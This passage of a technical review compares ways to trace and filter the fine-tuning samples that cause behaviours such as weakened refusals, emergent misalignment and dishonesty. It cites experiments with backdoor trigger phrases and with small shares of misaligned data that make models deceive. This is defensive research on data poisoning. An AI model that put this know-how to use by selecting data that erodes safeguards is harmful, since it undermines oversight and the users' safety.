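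*DataShield* also ranks samples by activations, and it applies the ranking to ordinary data. It fine-tuned models on the 1,000 samples that each method ranked as most dangerous. *DataShield*'s selections led to the highest attack success rate in most combinations of model and dataset. This confirms that activations can find damaging samples in benign data, but the experiment did not test the effect of removing those samples from a full dataset.

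*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relies more on reading the text. A language model inspects a dataset and estimates how strongly training on it would push a model towards each of several faults, such as sycophancy. A classifier then reads each sample with those estimates as context and decides whether to drop it.

The experiment used 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, fine-tuning after forecast-based filtering added the least misalignment on all four models, though a plain classifier tied with it on one. Comparisons with randomly removing the same number of samples gave mixed results. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the forecast-based filter's advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error. The method is promising for datasets whose faults form a visible pattern, but there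 is no clear evidence yet that it makes models behave better.

### Limits of removal

Paulo and colleagues stress that low-influence samples still cause misalignment, so even a perfect ranking does not make the samples at the bottom safe. The models trained on the mildest 5% of the bad advice gave 20% misaligned answers, compared with less than 5% for the original model. Removing the worst fifth of an entirely bad dataset lowered misalignment by only five points, so someone who knows that a dataset is bad should discard all of it.

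A small amount of bad data left after filtering may also be enough to cause harm. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* reports that fine-tuning on otherwise ordinary data led to dishonest behaviour when as little as 1% of the samples were misaligned. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put that share at 1% to 5% and found that lowering it improved honesty only marginally. The two papers describe very similar experiments, so they may not be independent evidence.

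A filter would need high recall to get below such a threshold. In a dataset of 10,000 samples with 500 bad ones, it would have to remove at least 81% of the bad samples to bring their share under 1%. In Rosser and Lee's test, EK-FAC removed 71% of the bad samples, even though it could discard half the data.

The same test suggests that the threshold is not universal. The judge left 163 samples of bad financial advice, or 2.7% of the remaining data, and none of the retrained model's 800 answers was misaligned. The samples a judge misses may be the mildest, and the test did not check for the kind of dishonesty that *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) measured. The threshold seems to depend on which bad samples remain and which behaviour is tested.

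For some behaviours, there may be no small set of responsible samples to remove. Rosser and Lee also took a partly trained OLMo 3 model, trained it further on about 25,000 ordinary samples, and studied seven habits it picked up, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the samples for each habit with gradients, activations, probes and a judge, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For nearly every habit, no method did clearly better than random removal.

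Only about 0.2% of the samples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of samples ranked most suspect did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold type either. Most of the habits appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out that character.

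Refusal was the main exception. Training on coding problems did not increase it, and removing the samples ranked highest for it by the probe or the judge made the model refuse less. When Rosser and Lee added such samples to the coding data, refusals returned. Because refusal depends on particular samples, a filter can help preserve it by keeping them, but does more harm if it discards refusals by mistake, as SafeTulu did.

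## Controlled tests of whether the scores find what they claim

Scores can trace a fault to particular samples only if a high score reflects how training on a sample affected the model, not just how closely the sample resembles the target. Researchers have tested this by planting the samples to be found, or by training a second model without them.

### The negative results of 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that the scores mostly fail. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, then ranked the training samples by the plain dot product of gradients, by two influence-function approximations (LiSSA and DataInf), and by the similarity of hidden states.

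The training data for the first task combined 20 answers to harmful requests with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary Alpaca samples. Training on the largest mixture raised Llama's attack success rate from 0.24% to 90.48%, while training on ordinary samples alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful samples as a group clearly caused the increase. Given a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, a good score should therefore rank the harmful samples first. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama's top-ranked sample was harmful and the percentage of its top 20 samples that were harmful.

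| Harmful share of the data | Gradient: top sample | Gradient: top 20 | Hidden states: top sample | Hidden states: top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 65.4 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 32.8 | 97.5 | 49.7 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 13.4 | 97.7 | 51.3 |

A random ranking would match the first column. In the largest mixture, the gradient score put a harmful sample first far less often than chance would. A dot product does not correct for length, so a few ordinary samples with very long gradients probably topped nearly every ranking. Ranking by hidden states almost always found one harmful sample but missed about half of the rest. On Mistral, only 16.1% of the top 20 samples ranked by hidden states were harmful in the largest mixture, compared with 10.7% for gradients.

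The second task tested whether the score matches a test example to training samples of the same class. On Llama, the sample ranked highest by gradient had the right class 26.7% of the time for five emotions and 14.0% for ten grammatical transformations, which is little better than guessing. For ten kinds of arithmetic problem, it had the right class 98.0% of the time. The third task used backdoor phrases such as "sudo mode". The top sample contained the right phrase 72.0% of the time when the data had one phrase, and 42.6% when it had five. When samples were ranked by hidden states instead, the top sample was right at least 88.5% of the time on all these tests.

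These tests assume that the samples with the right label are the influential ones, which can be wrong. In one example from Li and colleagues, the harmful answer is a numbered list of steps for insider trading, and DataInf's top-ranked sample is a numbered list of ways to recycle paper. Li and colleagues treat this ranking as an error, but He and colleagues found that training on harmless lists can weaken refusals considerably, so the recycling list may have contributed to the harmful answer.

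### Three explanations for the failures

The 2024 paper's first explanation for the failure is error in the curvature estimate. It argues that if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, so the corrected score is little more than a dot product. This approximation holds only if the damping outweighs the curvature. With a curvature of 1 in one direction and $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse is 0.99 in that direction and 100 in the flat ones. A plain gradient score also failed, and errors in the curvature estimate cannot explain that because the score contains no inverse Hessian.

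The second explanation is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient-based rankings rose and fell between checkpoints during fine-tuning. The one-step derivation holds at any weights, so it doesn't require convergence, but rankings that vary this much between checkpoints are a practical problem for plain scores too.

The third is that changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama's weights by a distance of 0.13 on both harmful and ordinary data, yet attack success rose by 90.71 points with the harmful data and 0.24 with the ordinary data. This is weak evidence against alignment scores, because they depend on the direction of a change as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if they had moved at right angles to each other ($\sqrt{0.13^2+0.13^2} \approx 0.18$). The more serious problem is that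 lowering the loss on example answers can fail to change behaviour, which affects both plain and corrected scores.

Later results are evidence against the general conclusion. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same kinds of grammar and arithmetic tasks on Llama 2 13B in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. For a class of *n* samples, both papers report what share of the *n* top-ranked samples belong to that class.

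| Task and score | Llama 2 7B (2024) | Llama 2 13B (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, plain gradient | 12.6% | 71.0% |
| Grammar, DataInf | 24.4% | 96.2% |
| Arithmetic, plain gradient | 85.1% | 26.6% |
| Arithmetic, DataInf | 85.2% | 97.4% |

DataInf did well on both tasks the second time. The plain gradient did much better than before on one task and far worse on the other, which suggests that results depend too much on the model and the fine-tuning set-up for either paper to settle the question. Paulo and colleagues' success at filtering emergent misalignment is also evidence that the answer is not always "no". Their target contrasted good and bad answers, whereas the 2024 tests used a single harmful answer.

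### Matched models with and without a property

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a way to check which training samples should score high. They picked a property of text, such as a grammatical construction, and trained two models from the same initial weights, one on the full corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model gets a test item right, it most likely learned the answer from the removed sentences, so a good scoring method should give those sentences high scores.

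The researchers trained GPT-2-type models, which are old and small by current standards, from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in the grammatical property being tested, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. For each item that only the full model passed, the researchers ranked 5 million training sentences with three scores. The first was the cosine similarity of compressed gradients. The other two, TrackStar and K-FAC, also correct for curvature. TrackStar estimates curvature from the spread of the gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer.

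They ranked the sentences by a contrast between the correct sentence $x^+$ and the incorrect one $x^-$:

$$\Delta(z) = s(z, x^+) - s(z, x^-)$$

This is the same idea as a two-sided target. The table gives results for the largest models. The middle columns show the percentage of items each model passed, where guessing would give 50%. The last three show the percentage of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property.

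| Correct and incorrect sentence | Full model | Model without the property | Plain gradient | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few / all cars | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

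The second model still did very well on sentences with "there", perhaps because the filter didn't remove them all. A manual check found that it caught only 78%. K-FAC was the best scoring method on all four properties. The plain gradient beat TrackStar by more than 20 points on questions with "which", although Sindlinger and colleagues call the plain gradient consistently the weakest.

Ranking by the contrast helped most in the hardest cases. For words like "anymore" and "himself", it found far more of the right sentences than ranking by the correct sentence alone, but the two methods gave similar results for "there", the questions and the facts described below. Refusals may be more like "anymore" and "himself", because a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request share so much.

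The second setting was knowledge of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The researchers removed every sentence that mentions both halves of a fact, and also those that mention only one half, unless that name is too common. Such facts are hard to isolate, and removing the sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, which left 52 facts to test in a general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences in the general corpus mentioned both halves, and 26% in Wikipedia. Both figures are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up 0.61% of the general corpus and 1.20% of Wikipedia.

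Sindlinger and colleagues used BM25 as a baseline. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It found sentences with "himself" and similar words perfectly, while K-FAC scored 30.3%. This comparison favors keyword search because the researchers used those same words to identify the property. BM25 also matched the best gradient score on the questions and did worse everywhere else. On facts, the contrast put BM25 at a disadvantage, because when the two sentences differ only in "France" and "Germany", BM25 can only search for "France".

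### What else a high-scoring sample can share

Most of the sentences that lacked a grammatical property were still relevant to it. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help with "the boy hurt himself", since it also links a pronoun to the boy.

For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some misses stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of a different country. About 22% of the top ten had no proper verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to dividing each gradient by its length.

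A simplified calculation shows how that happens. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the target gradient points equally along the directions for "Warsaw" and "Poland". A four-token fragment that contains only "Warsaw" has a total gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.35 with the target. A 25-token sentence that contains both names has a total gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.28. The fragment therefore ranks first, even though it doesn't mention Poland. Ranking by the dot product of the summed gradients would reverse the order, with 1.41 for the sentence and 0.71 for the fragment, but it would also favour long texts in general.

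Some sentences counted as misses may have influenced the model. A model can learn to favour "Warsaw" as an answer just from frequent mentions of the city. The researchers had also removed many single-name sentences from the second model's data, yet counted them as misses when a score found them, so the figures of 35% and 26% are probably too low.

However, another result suggests that for the questions and for words like "himself", much of the score reflects similarity between texts, whether or not the model learned anything from the sentence. If a score reflects what the model learned from a sentence, it should work better for test items the model has learned than for those it has not. It usually did, but for these two properties the difference was small.

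Shared topics and layouts may similarly explain the failures of one-sided targets in safety data. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in large fine-tuned models, because it used small models trained from scratch, with a single random seed.

### Networks that have not reached a minimum

Theorists have raised three objections to the scores, and the oldest concerns influence functions, which assume that training has reached a minimum. Networks usually stop short of one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between an influence score and a leave-one-out effect into five parts:

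- Retraining starts from random weights, while the score describes a change from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- An unfinished model would change with further training even if no sample were missing.
- The score replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap on every task they tried, from regression to language modelling. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. Starting from the trained weights $\theta_s$, they describe the solution of

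$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta, \theta_s)\; -\; \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\; +\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the model's predictions on training sample $i$ have moved. In words, the model should get slightly worse at sample $z$ while its other predictions and its weights stay close to where they were. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped score, with the usual Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, is exact for this problem. That is true for an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$, and removing a whole sample still requires the straight-line approximation.

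Without the first term, the result reduces to the plain gradient score, much as it did when Wei and colleagues dropped the Hessian. The plain gradient score estimates the effect of unlearning a sample without regard to the model's other predictions. A sample can score high because unlearning it would disturb the model broadly. *Steering by Influence* argues that the curvature correction favours effects specific to the target.

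The objection is weaker against plain scores in another respect, because their derivation doesn't assume a minimum. But a developer who filters data before fine-tuning wants to know how a complete run would have turned out without the sample, and neither score measures that directly. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) adds that the effect of removing a sample needs a more careful definition when a model's behaviour affects what data it trains on next, as in reinforcement learning, because removing one sample also changes the samples that follow.

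### Noise between training runs

The second objection is that the randomness of training can hide the effect of a single sample. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, agree, but they reject the conclusion that influence functions therefore fail. They define a sample's effect as the change in the distribution of outcomes across runs, because two runs on identical data give different models. If a predicted effect poorly matches the difference between one pair of runs, the reason may only be that the pair was noisy.

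Suppose the target loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one sample shifts its mean by 0.0001. Measuring this shift with a standard error of half its size takes $2 \times 0.01^2 / 0.00005^2 = 80{,}000$ runs with the sample and as many without. If removing a group of samples shifts the mean by 0.01, the same relative precision takes only eight runs with the group and eight without. A filtering experiment can therefore give a clear result when a leave-one-out test on the same model cannot.

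Averaging over seeds reduces the noise in both the measured effect and the score. Using the same seed with and without the sample also helps, as long as the two runs stay similar. But an average can hide a sample's effect on how much runs vary. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the mean prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also predicted that certain handwritten digits would mainly affect the variance, and retraining confirmed this. A sample in a safety dataset might likewise leave average refusal rates unchanged but make an occasional run turn out badly, and a score designed to predict the mean could miss it.

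### Why the effects of a group do not add up

The third objection is that scores add up across samples, but the samples' real effects may not. The clearest case is the duplicates that Garima and colleagues warned about, and a small example shows how far off each score is.

A toy model has one weight $w$, which starts at 0 and measures how readily the model complies with harmful requests. The target loss, on refusals, is $w$. Two nearly identical samples each have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and pull $w$ towards 1. The rest of the data adds a loss of $0.01w^2$, which pulls $w$ weakly back towards 0. Training on everything gives $w = 0.990$. Removing one of the two samples gives $w = 0.980$, because the other still pulls $w$ almost as far. Removing both leaves $w$ at 0.

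The table compares the actual change in target loss with several scores. For each score, the last column gives the sum of the two samples' values.

| | One sample | Both samples |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of removal | −0.0097 | −0.990 |
| Gradient score at the initial weights | −1 | −2 |
| TracIn over 300 full-batch steps of size 0.01 | −0.52 | −1.04 |
| Gradient score at the final weights | −0.0099 | −0.0198 |
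| Influence function at the final weights | −0.0049 | −0.0098 |

Removing both samples has about 100 times the effect of removing one. A perfect leave-one-out ranking would place both below a unique sample whose removal lowers the target loss by just 0.02. The gradient score at the initial weights is strongly negative for each, so a filter would probably remove both, which is correct. TracIn divides the credit between the two samples, and the sum of their scores is close to the true total.

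By the end of training, the model fits both samples well, so their gradients are tiny and the last two scores do not reveal the danger. A developer who traces a fault with gradients from the finished model could therefore overlook samples that exist in several versions. Scoring the data before training carries a smaller risk. If the cut-off falls between the scores of two near-copies, the filter removes only one and has almost no effect, but the scores will usually be close enough that it removes both.

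The influence function fails here because it divides by the curvature of the full training loss, 2.02. Removing one sample reduces the curvature to 1.02, and removing both reduces it to 0.02. Dividing the summed gradients at the final weights by these reduced curvatures gives the exact effects, −0.0097 and −0.990. Koh, Ang and colleagues use this correction, called a Newton step, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) to explain why influence functions tend to underestimate the effects of groups. The correction requires a lot of computation because every group needs its own inverse Hessian.

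Koh and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the example. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the samples, and chose many of the groups so that their members resembled one another. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99. The predicted sizes were often far off, but a filter uses only the order. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, and could not fully explain why the predicted order was so accurate on real datasets.

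Their results have two limits that matter for conflicting samples. The tests used logistic regression, which has a single minimum, unlike a neural network. And the tendency to underestimate did not hold for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. These are the groups a safety filter is meant to find, so removing them may help less than the scores predict.

For neural networks, retraining on random subsets, the test used for *LoRIF*, can pick up effects that leave-one-out misses. For example, a random half of the data omits both of two near-copies about a quarter of the time, while leave-one-out always keeps one of them. *TRAK* (2023) reports that 100 to 500 models are enough for this test, and that influence-function estimators did poorly on it for standard image and language tasks. Because duplicates can hide each other's effects, Sindlinger and colleagues removed exact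 duplicates from their general corpus before training. They cite *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Yuzheng Hu and colleagues, 2024) among the evidence that leave-one-out misses group effects. If near-copies are common, it makes sense to cluster the samples first and score whole clusters.

### Following the whole training run

Unrolling addresses the first objection because it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. It traces the effect of one sample through every step of an actual run. The formula that Deng and colleagues tested does this for a sample left out of a single step. If training uses the sample in several steps, the total effect is the sum of the effects from each of them.

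Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that this calculation approaches the influence function in long runs, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably and that the weights settle into a local minimum, but it allows the loss to have more than one minimum. In a small regression network, the correlation between the calculation and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training. The theorem supports curvature-corrected scores for models trained to convergence, but a short fine-tuning run may end long before the two agree.

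Unrolling tends to match retraining better than influence functions do, but it takes much more computation. The direct calculation keeps a separate vector for each training sample, with one entry per trainable weight, and updates it at every step. SOURCE and MAGIC are more practical versions. Sindlinger and colleagues say these could agree more closely with leave-one-out effects, but left them out because they scale poorly to many queries. That may be acceptable for a safety audit with one fixed target. Unrolling would still need a completed training run to analyse, so it is better suited to tracing a fault than to filtering new data.

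### Flat validation minima

Ye and colleagues locate the main error elsewhere. Even a perfect estimate of how the weights change can give a bad score, they argue, if the loss on the validation set (a set of trusted examples, which acts as the target set) curves sharply around the current weights. Their remedy is to train the model further on that set until it reaches a flat region, then score each sample by

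$$g_z^\top H_{\text{val}}^{-1}\, g_z,$$

where $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. On photos with many wrong labels, this raised the AUC for finding them from 0.657 with TracIn to 0.965. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on clean labels, which TracIn did not have.

In an ablation that replaced the new formula with the usual influence function but kept the same tuned model, the AUC was only 0.415, worse than chance. Near a minimum of the target loss, the target gradient almost vanishes, so any score that multiplies by it is mostly noise. The new score avoids this by leaving the target gradient out, but it is then always positive and doesn't change if the sample's gradient reverses direction. It can find samples that don't fit a model trained on clean data, such as mislabelled photos, but its sign doesn't show whether a sample weakens or strengthens refusals.

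## Evidence from choosing data for ordinary skills

Researchers have tested gradient scores more often for picking training samples that help with a task, such as mathematics or answering questions, than for finding samples that conflict with an objective. To pick helpful samples, the developer uses solved examples of the task as the target set, trains on the highest-scoring samples and discards the rest. The two uses are closely related, and Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* describes a follow-up to LESS in which He and colleagues searched for harmless-looking samples that weaken refusals.

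Samples that conflict with the task should rank at the bottom, so these experiments also give indirect evidence about what a low score means. A developer who keeps 5% of a dataset probably discards far more irrelevant samples than conflicting ones, and a good result may only mean that the highest-ranked samples are useful.

### Training on 5% of the data

In the original LESS experiments, Xia and colleagues selected 5% of the data for each of three benchmarks: MMLU, TyDiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems). They trained three models on these selections and on the full dataset. Training on the selected 5% gave the higher score in five of the nine comparisons, including all three on Mistral 7B. On Llama 2 7B, the average score was 49.3 with the selected data and 49.6 with all of it.

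The Mistral scores show where the gains came from:

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.4 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| Selected 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| All data | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

Xia and colleagues suspect that the full dataset contains irrelevant or harmful samples. But on BBH, a random 5% also beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, half the selected data's lead, so some of the harm came from the amount of training rather than from particular samples. On MMLU, every kind of fine-tuning made the model worse, and the selected samples did the least damage. We would expect this if conflicting samples rank low, but the model might instead have learned enough from the top samples to offset some general damage from fine-tuning.

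The discarded 95% of the data can also be useful. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the model trained on the selected data scored 21.0% and the model trained on the full dataset scored 30.5%, because the full dataset contained many samples similar to the test problems.

### Hidden states as a cheaper alternative

Xia and colleagues also ranked samples by the similarity of their last-token hidden states, which did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. For a question in Bengali about a passage, this method picked a Bengali sample about detecting hate speech, whereas LESS picked an English question about a passage. They conclude that gradients reflect the kind of reasoning a task needs. The shared layout of a passage followed by a question may also have helped LESS, since Kim and colleagues found that answer format can dominate a gradient.

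Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, got much better results from hidden states by using all the tokens. Their method, RDS+, represents a sample of $L$ tokens by a weighted average of the last layer's hidden states $h_i$, with more weight on later tokens:

$$r(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

The method then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the remaining sample most similar to the current example. For each of seven tasks, Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 samples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. The table gives the average scores.

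| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

The researchers did not run LESS on the larger pool because it would have needed three gradient passes over 5.8 million samples, which was more compute than they had. RDS+ needs only a forward pass.

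RDS+ and LESS are closer on the smaller pool than their averages suggest. About four-fifths of RDS+'s 2.2-point lead comes from one coding test, on which it scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. LESS scored 5.2 points higher on TyDiQA. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

When Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to pick one dataset for all seven tasks, 326,000 samples (about 6% of the large pool) did as well as the whole pool, and more than a million did better. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) presents a later method that compresses the representations. With 70,000 of two million samples, one version beat RDS+ by 1.36 points and the full dataset by 0.71. So removing low-ranked data can help slightly even when the ranking uses no gradients.

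### Testing the whole ranking

These studies differ in how they represent samples, how they choose among them and how much data they keep. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) varied these one at a time. It compared LESS gradients, RDS+ and a small off-the-shelf text-embedding model, using about 198,000 samples and five tasks: BBH, TyDiQA, GSM8K, coding problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The target sets had 8 to 81 examples.

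Their most informative experiment covers the low end of the ranking as well as the top. For each task and representation, they ranked the whole pool by selecting a sample for each target example in turn until none were left, then divided the ranking into ten equal groups. They trained Llama 2 7B on the first 500 samples from each group and measured the loss on the target examples and the task's test score.

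With LESS gradients, the loss rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest on every task. Distance under the other two representations predicted the loss poorly. On BBH, for example, the RDS+ group farthest from the target had the lowest loss. Gradients are therefore much better at predicting which data will lower the target loss, as expected of a score derived for that purpose.

LESS distance also predicted the test score well on four of the five tasks. But on four of the five tasks, training on the group closest by the text-embedding model gave a better test score than training on the group closest by LESS, even though it led to a much higher loss on the target examples.

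The results for the farthest group only partly support the low end of the ranking. A steady rise in loss shows that lower-ranked samples help less, but not that they make the model worse than it was before training. The 500 samples also came from the start of each group, so about 19,000 samples at the very bottom, where the strongest conflicts should be, went untested.

Small differences in rank also mattered little for test scores. Nayak and colleagues split the closest group into ten smaller ones and repeated the experiment. LESS still ordered the smaller groups correctly by loss, but their test scores were similar.

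### Newer models and other data

Nayak and colleagues repeated the tests on Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Gradient distance still predicted the loss on the target examples, but it predicted test scores less well on the newer, more heavily trained models, particularly SmolLM3 and Qwen3 on BBH and coding. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 did better with no fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected data. The pool may have contained nothing that could improve Qwen3, or the test questions may have been in its original training data.

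They then replaced the pool with 200,000 samples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection. Gradient distance again predicted the loss well and often predicted test scores, though less consistently. RDS+ and the text-embedding model now matched or beat LESS on BBH, coding and GSM8K, but LESS was still the best on TyDiQA.

The amount of data also affects the comparison. In the main experiments, with 500 to 10,000 selected samples, LESS scored best on three of the five tasks. Random samples often did worse than selected ones at small sizes but caught up as the datasets grew, and on some tasks they matched or beat several selection methods. This is possibly because LESS chose shorter samples than the other two representations, a difference that may matter more once a model has learned the basic form of the task.

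### Choosing samples from the scores

Even with the same gradients, the rule for picking samples makes a difference. Nayak and colleagues compared five:

| Rule | How it picks samples |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | Target examples take turns picking their closest remaining sample |
| Doubly greedy | Each sample gets its similarity to its closest target example, and the highest values win |
| KNN-Uniform | Each target example spreads equal weight over its nearest samples, and the samples with most weight win |
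| KNN-KDE | The same, with less weight for near-duplicates |
| Unbalanced optimal transport | An optimiser finds the cheapest way to spread the target examples' weight over the whole pool |

Round-robin worked best for small selections, and the last two did better for larger ones. This pattern disappeared with Dolci Instruct. The doubly greedy rule, which LESS originally used, did consistently worse than the others on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that most of the samples it selects are close to just a few target examples.

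Safety filters can have the same weakness. SafeTulu used a doubly greedy rule, with clusters of unsafe answers in place of target examples, and removed the samples most similar to their nearest cluster. If one kind of harm produces higher similarities than the rest, most of the removed samples could come from that kind. Removing the most similar sample for each cluster in turn would spread the removals more evenly, but nobody has tested this on safety data.

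Nayak and colleagues also found that, for the larger selections, scoring models with 135 million weights chose better training data for Llama 2 7B than Llama's own gradients did on three of the five tasks. But Pythia 160M, an older model of similar size, did no better than random selection on several tasks. Similarly, when Xia and colleagues used three Pythia models to select TyDiQA data for Llama 2 7B, the scores ranged from 48.7 to 53.0, compared with 52.7 for random data. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a small model makes a good scorer, so it makes sense to test the particular pair of scoring and target models first.

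### Why lower loss may not improve the test score

Nayak and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why data close to the target can still disappoint. In simplified form, it is

$$L_{\text{test}} \le W(S, Q) + W(Q, T) + L_S + \lambda + \text{sampling error}.$$

$S$ is the selected data, $Q$ the target examples and $T$ the test. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. $L_S$ is the loss on the selected data after training, and $\lambda$ is large if no single model can do well on all three sets.

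Choosing closer samples reduces the first term. Doing so cannot help if the target examples represent the test poorly, which is a real risk with only eight of them, and it may not help if the selected samples are noisy or contradict one another. The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than language models use, so the bound is more useful for identifying possible failures than as a numerical guarantee.

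The bound also concerns loss, while most tests count correct answers. The loss on a target example measures the probability of one solution, but a test accepts any solution that reaches the right answer. Suppose half of a model's solutions are detailed and 80% of those are right, while the other half are terse and 60% of those are right. Its accuracy is 70%. If the target solution is terse, training the model to write only terse solutions doubles that solution's probability and lowers the loss by about 0.69, but accuracy falls to 60%.

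A test by Xia and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models on the target examples themselves, which are the data most closely aligned with the target gradient. The trained model scored lower on the test than the original model in six of nine combinations of model and benchmark, even though they kept the checkpoint that did best on the target examples. Overfitting to so few examples probably contributed.

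A low score on a skill ranking therefore predicts a smaller improvement in loss more reliably than it predicts a worse model.

### Looking for harmful samples in reasoning data

Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, tested the low end more directly by removing only the samples they predicted to be harmful. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. On a separate set of 500 questions, this training corrected some of the model's wrong answers and made some of its right answers wrong. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training sample had contributed to the new answers in each group.

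They then retrained the model without the samples that contributed most to the wrong answers, without those that contributed least to the right ones, or without those that met both criteria. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Samples removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| Random 10% | 78.4% |
| 10% that contributed most to wrong answers | 78.8% |
| 20% that contributed least to right answers | 79.2% |
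| 10% chosen by RDS+ | 80.2% |
| 10% chosen by loss | 80.5% |
| 10% that met both criteria | 81.1% |

Removing the samples that met both criteria improved accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for removing samples at random. Removing samples based only on how much they contributed to wrong answers was hardly worthwhile. As in He and colleagues' experiment with two anchors, combining evidence from good and bad answers worked better than using bad answers alone.

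Each result comes from one training run, so the lead of less than a point over loss-based selection could be due to chance. When Humane and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the same reduced datasets, no method was consistently best. The experiment gives some evidence that the low end contains harmful samples, but not that they harm every model.

### Reinforcement learning needs fresh answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The training data contains no fixed answer to compute a gradient from, so the current model has to answer a problem before that problem can be scored. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion weights, generating answers took 8.9 times as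 long as a forward and backward pass.

Their method, CROPI, reuses answers that the original model wrote before training. For a problem $q$ with $K$ stored answers, it estimates the gradient of the expected reward as

$$\hat g(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{A_k}{T_k} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \nabla_\theta\, \frac{p_\theta(x_{k,t})}{p_0(x_{k,t})}.$$

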